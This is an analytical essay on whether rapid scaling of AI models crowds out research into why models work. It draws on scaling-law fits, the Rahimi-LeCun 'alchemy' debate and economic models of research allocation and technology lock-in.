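# Does rapid capability scaling crowd out understanding of why models work?

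## What scaling is, and what it means to know why a model works

Scaling is the practice of improving a machine learning model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Much of the progress in artificial intelligence since the late 2010s has come this way. Engineers can now produce a language model that writes working software, but nobody can explain in much detail why the training produced it. Some researchers suspect that the success of scaling is partly to blame for this gap, because its rewards have drawn people, money and machines away from the slower work of finding out why models work. That would be crowding out, in which one activity shrinks another by taking resources it would have had. Scaling may just as well have helped that work by giving researchers better tools and more interesting things to study. Testing either idea requires some agreement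 on what scaling involves and what would count as knowing why a model works.

### Training, parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers that govern those operations are the network's parameters. They start out random, so an untrained network's guesses are worthless. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks training down into an architecture (the arrangement of the operations), a set of data, a task and a learning rule. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next token. The model's error at this task, called its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token,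 averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2, in natural-logarithm units, means that the right token typically got a probability of about 14%.

The learning rule is an equation that the computer applies over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $\eta$ for a small step size that the engineers choose. At each step the computer works out whether increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Simon and colleagues stress that whoever runs the training can record every parameter and every slope at every step. The obstacle to an explanation is complexity, since billions of parameters change together in response to an enormous body of text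 that is itself hard to describe simply.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradients used to update the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

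### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates that, at this rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

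The 11% is a 2020 estimate and is easy to misapply, because it describes the whole loss under a law in which loss keeps falling toward zero with scale. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model could reach a loss of zero, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their line to flatten eventually. Later that year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) split the loss into a reducible part and an irreducible part, which scaling cannot remove. They could estimate the irreducible part for images and video but not for text.

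DeepMind's researchers put a floor into the law for text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for an ideal model. The term $A/N^a$ is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^b$ is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink. All five constants come from curve fitting. The original values were somewhat off because the fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered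 240 of the data points from a published plot and got $E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $a$ = 0.348 and $b$ = 0.366.

The table uses those values to show the effect of more compute. It starts from Chinchilla and increases model size and data in equal proportion, so each grows about 3.2 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (about 6 × 10²³ operations) | 0.157 | 1.974 |
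| Ten times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| A hundred times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and the first lowers the total loss by less than 3%. The 11% figure is therefore inconsistent with this formula, because it is too small for the reducible loss and, at this scale, too large for the total.

The formula is still widely used, and its weaknesses are now fairly well known. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested it against two large grids of training runs and found errors of several percent where model size and data were far out of balance. The errors arise because the formula adds its two penalties, treating them as independent. In the measured runs, increasing size and data together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Applying one extra exponent to the sum of the penalties cut the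 average error on the largest held-out runs in Meta's own grid from 5.2% to 0.7%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the older formula's forecasts also get worse as the compute gap widens between the small runs used for fitting and the large run being predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, accordingly classifies scaling laws as local empirical models, not theorems.

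"Returns to scale" here means the capability gained from additional compute and data. On the evidence above, those returns are predictable and diminishing. In the table, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the next by 0.035. In economics, a factory has increasing returns to scale if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. The loss curve doesn't show this, but diminishing returns in loss can coexist with increasing returns in the economic sense. Forethought, which calls the technical record "poor but predictable scaling", adds that the money a model earns may rise much faster than its measured quality. Loss is also an imperfect proxy for ability. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had begun to level off.

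### Forecasting, control and understanding

In this report, understanding a model means having an explanation of why it works that lets us predict what it will do in untested cases, account for its failures, and foresee the effects of changing the model or its training. This understanding comes in degrees, so a researcher may know how a network adds two numbers but have no idea how it writes a sonnet.

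By this standard, a good forecast is not enough. The classic example is Babylonian astronomy, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin contrasted with Greek astronomy in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). To predict Venus's next appearance, a Babylonian scribe went back eight years in the records and subtracted four days. For Saturn he went back 59 years. Later scribes computed positions by arithmetic, adding 30 degrees for Jupiter's advance in one stretch of the zodiac and 36 in another. These rules worked without any account of what a planet is or why it moves. The Greeks were obsessed with explanation but for a long time forecast rather badly, according to the Science 2.0 blog post *why greeks were theorists*, which draws on a history Toulmin wrote with June Goodfield.

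*The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* (Steele, 2025) reports that historians still disagree over whether Babylonian work was theoretical or merely fitted numbers to data. Even so, the contrast works as a test. For a planet with no entry in the archive, a scribe with only the look-back rule could have done nothing except start keeping records.

A scaling law is on the Babylonian side. Someone who has fitted the five constants can forecast the loss of a larger run, often to within a few percent, but cannot tell from the formula which abilities the larger model will have or why it will fail at a particular question. Engineers who switch to a different kind of text must fit the constants again. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

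Scaling laws may also be moving from observed regularity to explanation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the slope of the data curve from properties of text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ at a separation of $n$ tokens. A training set of $P$ tokens carries sampling noise of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, and a model can detect only the links that are stronger than this noise. This limits the usable context to about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens. As the context length $n$ grows, the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its floor shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model quickly learns to use all the usable context, the reducible loss must therefore fall as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. For simple children's-style stories, the measured values were $\gamma$ =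 0.325 and $\beta$ = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of small models that the team trained.

This account can make predictions that the fitted formula cannot, such as that text whose long-range links fade faster will yield slower improvement, other things equal. But the team estimated $\gamma$ using trained models, so the theory still requires some training runs, and the tests reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that changes in the data alter a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents. If that holds when data are the bottleneck, Cagnetta and colleagues are wrong about the effect of changing the text, and experiments on varied texts could show it. This kind of disagreement is a sign of explanation, because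 two fitted curves that match the same points leave nothing further to argue about.

Controlling a model's behaviour is also different from knowing why it works. A company can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, count the refusals and release it without knowing what changed inside the network. If a reworded request then gets through, the company can train against that wording too, still without being able to explain why the first round of training didn't carry over. This kind of control can be very useful, but it tends to fail in cases that nobody thought to test.

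Understanding a model is also different from building human knowledge into it, though a famous essay makes the two easy to confuse. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same pattern in games, speech and vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helped for a while. Progress then stalled until a more general method that could use far more computation overtook theirs. "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other", Sutton writes. That is a crowding-out claim, but it compares two ways of improving a system, adding human knowledge and adding computation. Studying a trained network does neither, so a reader can accept all of Sutton's history and still want to know why the winning systems work.

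Sutton's other lesson is that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If the same is true of trained networks, short explanations of what a model has learned may not exist, and shifting funding would not produce them. The essay gives no evidence on whether it is true of networks, because it is about what designers should build into AI systems. Sutton also objects that building in knowledge makes it harder to see how discovery works, which is a reason to study learning more closely.

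### Three kinds of research

Learning theory is the mathematical study of why and when training yields models that work on new data. According to Simon and colleagues, earlier researchers studied which functions a simple model can represent and when success on a limited sample carries over to new examples. Large neural networks do better than these classical guarantees can explain. Much recent work therefore studies simplified cases that mathematicians can solve, such as networks with purely linear operations or infinite width, and compares the results with real training runs. The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues belongs to this field. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about the field's future, but even they describe present understanding as primitive.

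Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace a finished model's behaviour to its internal parts and their interactions. They might record which parts become active when a model processes a place name, guess that some of them encode the country, and then alter those parts to see whether the model's answers change accordingly. The alteration matters because a part can be active during a behaviour without causing it. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own to physics. Learning theorists mostly look for laws governing broad quantities such as the loss, while interpretability researchers can ask why a particular model gave a particular answer.

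Efficiency research seeks the same performance from less compute, data or energy. It can draw on either of the other fields but does not have to, and Chinchilla is a good example. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of a tenfold increase in compute into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher also favored size, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their fitted curves that size and data should grow equally. They then used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run because it was smaller.

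Nobody on the Chinchilla project needed to know why the scaling-law exponents have the values they do, or what any of the model's 70 billion parameters contribute. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is a recipe that works without an explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train small models far past this ratio, accepting a higher loss than the same training budget could achieve, because the resulting models cost less to use. Efficiency can therefore improve a great deal without any gain in understanding, so counting every efficiency paper as research into why models work would overstate how much of that research exists.

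## What "crowding out" means and what would show it

In December 2017, Google computer scientist Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were accumulating tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain.

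In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer then at Facebook, called the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before the theory of flight. He argued that theorists, left to themselves, study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

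The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. A few days after the talk, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigor they mostly meant better experiments, controlled like those in physics, and only secondarily more theorems. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They also corrected one of their examples, a model that had stopped training properly after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. The failure was an ordinary bug, because the change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

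Neither side claimed that one kind of research had displaced the other. Rahimi and Recht thought the gap between practice and understanding had no single cause. LeCun's list shows only the order of events. Thermodynamics came after the steam engine, but the engine could have sped it up, delayed it or made no difference. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) makes a similar comparison with the same limit. It likens cryptography before its modern mathematical foundations to alchemy, and notes that alchemists apparently made many practical discoveries too.

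Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, made a much more direct accusation in November 2025. "Scaling sucked out all the air in the room," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said everyone began doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. His complaint carries some weight because he helped build the large models. But he was mainly talking about a shortage of new ways to build AI, which is a different problem from a shortage of explanations for why models work.

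### Less work, a smaller share, or less than there would have been

The claim that scaling has crowded out understanding can mean three things. The absolute version is that researchers now do less work on understanding than they used to. The relative version is that such work makes up a smaller share of the field's work than it used to. The counterfactual version is that researchers do less of it than they would have done without rapid scaling.

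Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them on why models work. Scaling takes off, and some years later the field publishes 10,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them on understanding. The absolute claim is false, because the count has risen fivefold. The relative claim is true, because the share has halved from 20% to 10%. The counterfactual claim remains undecided, because it depends on how the field would have developed without scaling. If understanding would have kept its 20% share, the answer turns on how large the field would have become:

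| Papers a year without scaling | Of these, on understanding | Difference scaling made |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 600 more |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 fewer |

Inferring counterfactual crowding out from the halved share alone requires assuming that the field would have grown more than fivefold even without rapid scaling. This is a strong assumption, since the field grew largely because its products started to work.

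The totals also don't show whether researchers switched topics. The field gained 9,000 papers a year, of which 800, or about 9%, were on understanding. The share may have fallen only because newcomers were less likely to work on understanding, while the original researchers all carried on as before. But the totals would be the same if everyone who wrote the original 200 papers had left for scaling and newcomers had more than replaced them. Distinguishing these cases requires following individual researchers over time.

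Economists have debated for decades whether government spending on research and development (R&D) displaces private spending. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed some thirty studies and found conflicting answers. The more careful studies tended to find that the two kinds of spending reinforce each other, but the reviewers did not consider the question settled. They mainly criticized researchers for not adequately specifying the "experiment" they had in mind, meaning what they were comparing with what. They also warned about hidden factors that influence both kinds of spending. A promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Excitement about AI could raise spending on both large training runs and interpretability in the same way.

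A more recent study, *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025), comes closer to a real counterfactual by using defence research, whose budgets change largely for military and political reasons and much less because an industry has become commercially attractive. It found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D brought, on average, a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. Scaling has no obvious equivalent of a defence budget, because companies buy more compute when AI looks promising. The result also concerns two sources of R&D funding, so it shows that crowding in can happen, but not that scaling is likely to crowd in understanding.

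Spending can also be a misleading measure of how much research is done. In discussing tax credits, David and colleagues point out that a subsidy can leave companies' R&D spending looking healthy while the amount of actual research falls, if the price of researchers and equipment rises enough. Similarly, if an interpretability team's budget doubles while salaries triple, the team has to employ fewer people, which would be visible in a headcount but not in spending figures.

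Paper counts are an imperfect measure too. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that a network's behaviour already has an exact mathematical explanation, in terms of its inputs, parameters and gradients, which describes what happens but gives no useful understanding. The paper also argues that many of the puzzles that occupy deep learning researchers do not arise in practical settings, and that researchers should weigh the value of solving them. A thousand papers could therefore add less understanding than two hundred good ones. Counting theorems instead would miss most of what Rahimi and Recht asked for.

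### Crowding in

Simon and colleagues argue that scaling has encouraged work on understanding, which would be crowding in, the opposite of crowding out. The success of neural networks drew in researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Larger models also showed behaviour that nobody could study before, such as an apparent tendency of separately trained networks to develop similar internal representations. In their view, the search for a theory changed from a branch of mathematics into an empirical science with plenty to measure. This is what we would expect from LeCun's remark about practical importance.

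This account is plausible, but it comes from people arguing for their own field's prospects, and they do not estimate how many newcomers would have come anyway. Crowding in and crowding out can happen at the same time. The fame of large models might bring a physicist into interpretability while demand for those models raises the price of the chips she needs. The balance could easily differ among learning theory, interpretability and efficiency research.

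### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that scaling has harmed understanding runs like this:

1. Scaling pays reliably.
2. People, money and attention are limited.
3. They move to what pays.
4. Understanding therefore advances more slowly than it would have.
5. The delay is costly.

**Scaling is a reliable investment.** Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that buys more compute and data knows it will get something, whereas one that asks researchers to make discoveries may get nothing. The main objection is that the returns shrink and the data run out, and Sutskever himself thinks the field has gone back to an "age of research". This only partly weakens the premise, because an investor may still prefer a shrinking return to a gamble. Useful evidence would be a record of whether large training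 runs delivered the gains their backers had forecast, and of how companies spent their budgets when the runs fell short.

Scaling could crowd out understanding by competing for limited people, money and attention, and economic evidence gives this some support. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* finds that most R&D spending goes on salaries and that the supply of researchers responds only weakly to pay. When the US government spends more on R&D, a significant part of the money goes into higher wages for scientists and engineers. If AI works the same way, a scaling boom makes every other kind of AI research more expensive to staff. The objection is that the supply of researchers grows over time, as it did when physicists and mathematicians moved into the field. Data on wages, headcounts and where new researchers came from would show which effect was larger.

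Compute may be less of a constraint than it appears. Sutskever argued that testing an idea takes some compute but seldom the largest amount available. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people validated it at larger and larger scales. A researcher with modest compute may discover something but be unable to persuade anyone that it holds for the models that matter.

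**Researchers move to the work that gets rewarded.** Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes how this could happen through peer review. He argues that reviewers tend to treat size and complexity as signs of depth, and that competition for the best benchmark score favours results that take a lot of compute and data. He thinks this leads to too little investment in small experiments that test why something works. In the experiments he has in mind, researchers start with an idea about a mechanism, work out what pattern it should produce in a real model, and look for that pattern. His argument fits many researchers' complaints, but he does not measure how much work reviewers have discouraged.

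People also choose topics out of curiosity or concern about safety, or because they cannot compete on compute and need a subject that depends less on it. Scaling could push this last group toward studying why models work. Economists have formal models of such choices, but career records would be better evidence. If the premise is right, researchers who gained access to large amounts of compute should have left explanatory work more often than otherwise similar colleagues without that access.

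**Understanding therefore advances more slowly.** This does not follow automatically from the first three premises. A line of research can lose people and still advance if those who remain have better material to work with. It can also be stuck for reasons that more people would not have fixed. Diaz-Rodriguez criticizes theory nearly as harshly as benchmark-chasing, writing that theorems about idealized networks rarely yield predictions that anyone can check in a real model. If he is right, moving money from large training runs into that kind of theory would have produced more theorems but not much more understanding. It would help to list the main advances in understanding since about 2020, note which ones depended on large models, and check whether the lines of work people abandoned were still producing results when they left.

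**The delay causes harm.** Evidence for this would be failures that testing missed and a better explanation could have prevented. If testing reliably caught such failures first, the delay would matter much less. The usual argument that explanation can wait is that companies can test and correct their models without it. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) holds that scaling has reduced the need for explanation, though he thinks that reliably aligning powerful systems with human aims will require it.

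Someone could accept some of these premises and reject others. They could agree that researchers follow the rewards and still think that understanding has gained on balance, or agree that scaling slowed understanding but doubt that this did much harm. The first three premises are also much easier to check than the fourth, which depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### Tests for historical cases

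Older fields offer some help with the fourth premise. Where an explanation did eventually arrive, historians can see what it required and who was working on it beforehand. Three conditions have to hold before it is fair to say that brute force, meaning large-scale search or computation without an account of the mechanism, delayed understanding:

- A rival line of explanatory work existed at the time.
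- It lost support because brute force succeeded.
- It could have succeeded earlier with the tools of its time.

Crowding out requires a rival research programme to displace. LeCun's examples, at least as he tells them, don't show crowding out, because he names no programme of research on heat or flight that the engineers displaced.

The condition about lost support is harder to check, because research programmes often decline for internal reasons and their supporters then blame the competition. But if a programme was already losing students and grants before the brute-force method had its first big success, that success cannot have started the decline. Statements from the time by funders and departing researchers are better evidence than memoirs.

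The last condition distinguishes a delay from a mere change of staff. If the explanation needed instruments or data that did not yet exist, the project would have stalled even if people had stayed. If it needed data that the brute-force work itself produced, then brute force probably led to the explanation sooner. The most convincing evidence of a delay would be a small group that kept using the old tools and found the explanation, or a later solution that used nothing unavailable at the time of the decline.

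If LeCun's reply to Rahimi is right, a demand for theory once crowded out a method that worked, and this reverse case is a good one to try the tests on. He says machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. The field turned to methods with mathematical guarantees. His list of those methods includes a dig at random features, the subject of Rahimi and Recht's award-winning paper.

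With the roles reversed, the case meets the condition that a rival existed, and on LeCun's account that rival lost support because its competitors had the better theory. Whether neural networks could have succeeded much earlier is less clear. LeCun says they already worked well in many situations. Sutskever recalls in the interview with Patel that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. If compute was the main obstacle, more tolerance for unexplained methods would have kept more people working on neural networks in those years, but the networks might not have succeeded much sooner.

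## Why researchers may follow the returns to scale

The argument that scaling has harmed understanding assumes that researchers move toward the work with the greatest rewards. These include salaries, jobs, citations, access to machines and the pleasure of seeing something work. If scaling produces more of what people want, it is sensible for the field to put more resources into it and a smaller share into understanding. It is harder to establish whether the rewards pull researchers further toward scaling than is good for the field.

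### A small model of the choice

Suppose a research community has resources $R$, meaning all its working time, money and machines, and divides them between scaling ($x$) and understanding ($y$). Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the spending on either activity always adds the same benefit, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. The weights $s$ and $u$ say how much the community values each activity. It then chooses $x$ and $y$ to maximize

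$$s\ln x + u\ln y, \qquad x + y = R$$

At the best split, moving one more unit of resources from one activity to the other gains nothing, so the marginal returns are equal: $s/x = u/y$. Substituting $x = R - y$ gives

$$y = R\,\frac{u}{u+s}$$

| Case | $s$ | $u$ | $R$ | Share to understanding | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Scaling pays more, same resources | 9 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
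| Scaling pays more, resources grow tenfold | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Value of understanding rises in step | 9 | 2.25 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Value of understanding rises faster | 9 | 3 | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |

With $u$ fixed at 1, raising $s$ from 4 to 9 halves the share of resources that goes to understanding, regardless of the total. The amount that goes to understanding still rises if total resources more than double. Because $R$ is an input to the model, the model does not settle the counterfactual claim.

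The last two rows show crowding in. There are decent reasons to expect $u$ to rise with $s$. A company that sells a model to hospitals has more use for an explanation of the model's errors than a laboratory whose model can barely write a complete sentence, and a model that writes software gives researchers more to explain. If $u$ rises in proportion to $s$, the share stays at 20%. The relative version of the crowding-out claim therefore depends on whether $u$ grows more slowly than $s$, which could easily be true of learning theory but not of interpretability.

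The assumption of logarithmic returns is generous to understanding, which always gets a share because the first few units spent on a neglected activity are extremely valuable. With constant returns, the community would put everything into whichever activity had the larger weight. The model also assumes that one person chooses for the whole community. Real researchers choose for themselves, and several economists have studied how such individual choices can lead to worse results for the group.

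### Crowded problems and races

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assume a fixed number of researchers who choose among open problems of known value. Each person added to a problem raises the chance of solving it by less than the one before. Everyone working on a problem has an equal chance of being first and collecting the reward. A researcher therefore chooses a problem by its average reward per person, while a planner who cared about the whole field would consider how much one more person adds.

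In an example with made-up numbers, forty researchers choose between a hot problem worth 4 and a quiet one worth 1, and $m$ people working on a problem solve it with probability $m/(m+10)$. Each person's expected reward is $4/(m+10)$ on the hot problem and $1/(m+10)$ on the quiet one. People switch until the two rewards are equal, which leaves 38 on the hot problem and 2 on the quiet one, for a total expected value of 3.33. A planner maximizing that total would put 30 on the hot problem and 10 on the quiet one, for 3.50. The eight extra people on the hot problem add only 0.17 to its expected value but collect 0.67 in expected rewards, most of which would otherwise have gone to colleagues who would probably have solved the problem without them.

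Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that this bias toward hot problems holds under the standard assumptions of patent-race models. It disappears if every 1% increase in the number of researchers on a problem raises the chance of discovery by the same percentage, however many already work on it. In a rough calculation that assumes researchers never change problems, the best allocation of researchers was worth at most about 20% more than the one competition produces.

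Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be far larger when researchers move on after each discovery. When one person solves a problem, everyone else working on it bears the burden of switching. Competitors also have little reason to leave a good problem for later, even though it would still be there. In their two-person example, the problems are worth 3 and 1, and the chance of solving a problem is 3/8 with one researcher and 1/2 with two. Over one period, putting both people on the better problem is as good as splitting them up. Over two periods, splitting them up at first is slightly better, with a total expected value of 2.55 against 2.50, but two competitors would still both start on the better problem.

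"Hot" here means a high expected return for the effort, so an easy problem of modest value can be hot too. Scaling seems to fit this description, since a larger training run is expensive but fairly likely to yield a better model. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed supply of researchers, which is an awkward fit for AI, but they expect their results to hold if the supply can grow to some extent.

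In a related model, *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that firms race toward easy projects of lower value. A second distortion can pull firms toward difficult inventions that let them keep more of the social value, so the theory does not always predict short-termism.

In a later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (2022), Bryan, Lemus and Guillermo Marshall illustrate the race with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug is worth 6 if it comes first. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first invention has already dealt with part of the problem. Inventing the vaccine first therefore yields a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11.

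Now suppose the drug takes half as long to invent. Per unit of time, a firm can expect 12 from working on the drug for every 10 from the vaccine. A firm without rivals would also consider what remains to be invented afterward. A firm with ninety-nine equal rivals has only a 1% chance of making the remaining invention, so it concentrates on being first at something. In this model, making a field more lucrative attracts more firms and intensifies the race. Firms can then produce more inventions but choose worse ones to work on.

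Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of the effect using the projects that drug companies chose in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the socially best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers assumed that firms captured the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore mattered less than the ordinary problem that inventors cannot charge for all the good they do. That problem is probably serious for explanations of AI models too, since a company that publishes an explanation gives its competitors most of the benefit.

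The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). In his model, researchers can improve either the technology that people use today or an alternative that people will want at some unknown time in the future. Before the alternative becomes profitable, somebody else may build a better version on top of an early improvement and take the profits. Society still benefits from the early work, but the person who did it may earn nothing. Too many researchers therefore work on the current technology, and a planner would choose a more varied set of projects and get faster growth.

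Explanatory work on neural networks is partly like this. A theorist may spend years on a result that becomes useful only after others have extended it, and those others may get most of the credit. But the comparison is imperfect because these economists are writing about rival inventions. Bryan and colleagues assume that finding one project lowers the value of the other, whereas larger models may well raise the value of explaining them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, apply all three lines of theory to AI, but mainly to ask whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has squeezed out other ways of building AI systems. Those alternatives, such as symbolic reasoning programs, are rivals to neural networks in a way that explanations of the networks are not.

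### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

None of these models requires that a method improve with use. Many technologies do improve as people use them, and an early lead can then decide which one wins. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that an economy can get stuck with an inferior technology in this way even if everyone chooses rationally. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers do not care which side of the road they drive on, but each wants to be on the same side as the others. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

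In the model, two types of people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. One type naturally prefers A and the other B, but each existing user makes a technology more attractive to the next person. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A is locked in for good once its lead exceeds the B type's natural preference divided by the benefit that each user adds. If that preference is worth 10 points and each user adds half a point, people who naturally prefer B start choosing A when it leads by more than 20 users. If the two types are also equally common and their preferences equally strong, an early lead of seven users gives A about a two-in-three chance of winning.

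An AI method plausibly becomes more attractive as more people use it, because each user may write software for it, train students in it or give a chip company another reason to support it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its competitors. As Klinger and colleagues point out, many of the key ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s. One reason was the graphics processor, which companies had developed for video games. Deep learning's success then attracted investment in data and computing infrastructure, which further improved deep learning.

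This helps to explain why researchers stay with large neural networks, but its effect on understanding is less clear. The field may be locked into models that are unusually hard to explain, while more transparent designs lack the chips and software that would make them competitive. If so, a modest grant programme for those designs would probably achieve little, like the small payments to drivers. Researchers who try to explain the dominant models don't face this barrier, because they can use the same chips and software as everyone else. Lock-in even helps them, since a technique developed for one transformer has a good chance of working on the next.

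### Scores are easier to reward than explanations

Researchers compare their models on benchmarks, which are shared tests such as a set of images to label or questions to answer. A benchmark gives a score that a reviewer can quickly check against last year's. Judging an explanation of why a model works takes longer, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it explains anything.

Before the boom in large language models, *Winner's Curse?* (2018), by D. Sculley, Ali Rahimi and others, argued that the field put too much emphasis on beating previous methods and had let its experimental standards fall behind. It recommended ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to find out which ones matter. But a team that has already beaten the benchmark has little to gain from showing that parts of its method were unnecessary.

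In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that papers presented speculation as explanation and often failed to identify where an improvement had come from. They cited, for example, work by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who found that much of the reported progress from a series of new language-model designs came from more careful tuning of the training settings. An older design did better than the newer ones when it was tuned with the same care. Lipton and Steinhardt blamed the rapid growth of the field, a shortage of experienced reviewers and a feeling that strong results excuse weak arguments. These problems were well established by then, so the later race to scale language models cannot have created them, though it may have made them worse.

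Scaling could have crowded out understanding in the way Diaz-Rodriguez describes, by favoring whoever can use the most compute to raise a score. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, say that reviewers now ask for large-scale experiments and that benchmark success influences best-paper awards, tenure and funding. Many university laboratories cannot afford such experiments, which pushes them toward partnerships with industry. Varoquaux and colleagues describe these incentives persuasively but do not measure how often reviewers ask for large experiments or how many explanatory papers they reject. They have stronger evidence for a separate claim, that many applications don't need large models. For example, they cite studies in which simple statistical models did as well as deep learning on several medical prediction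 tasks.
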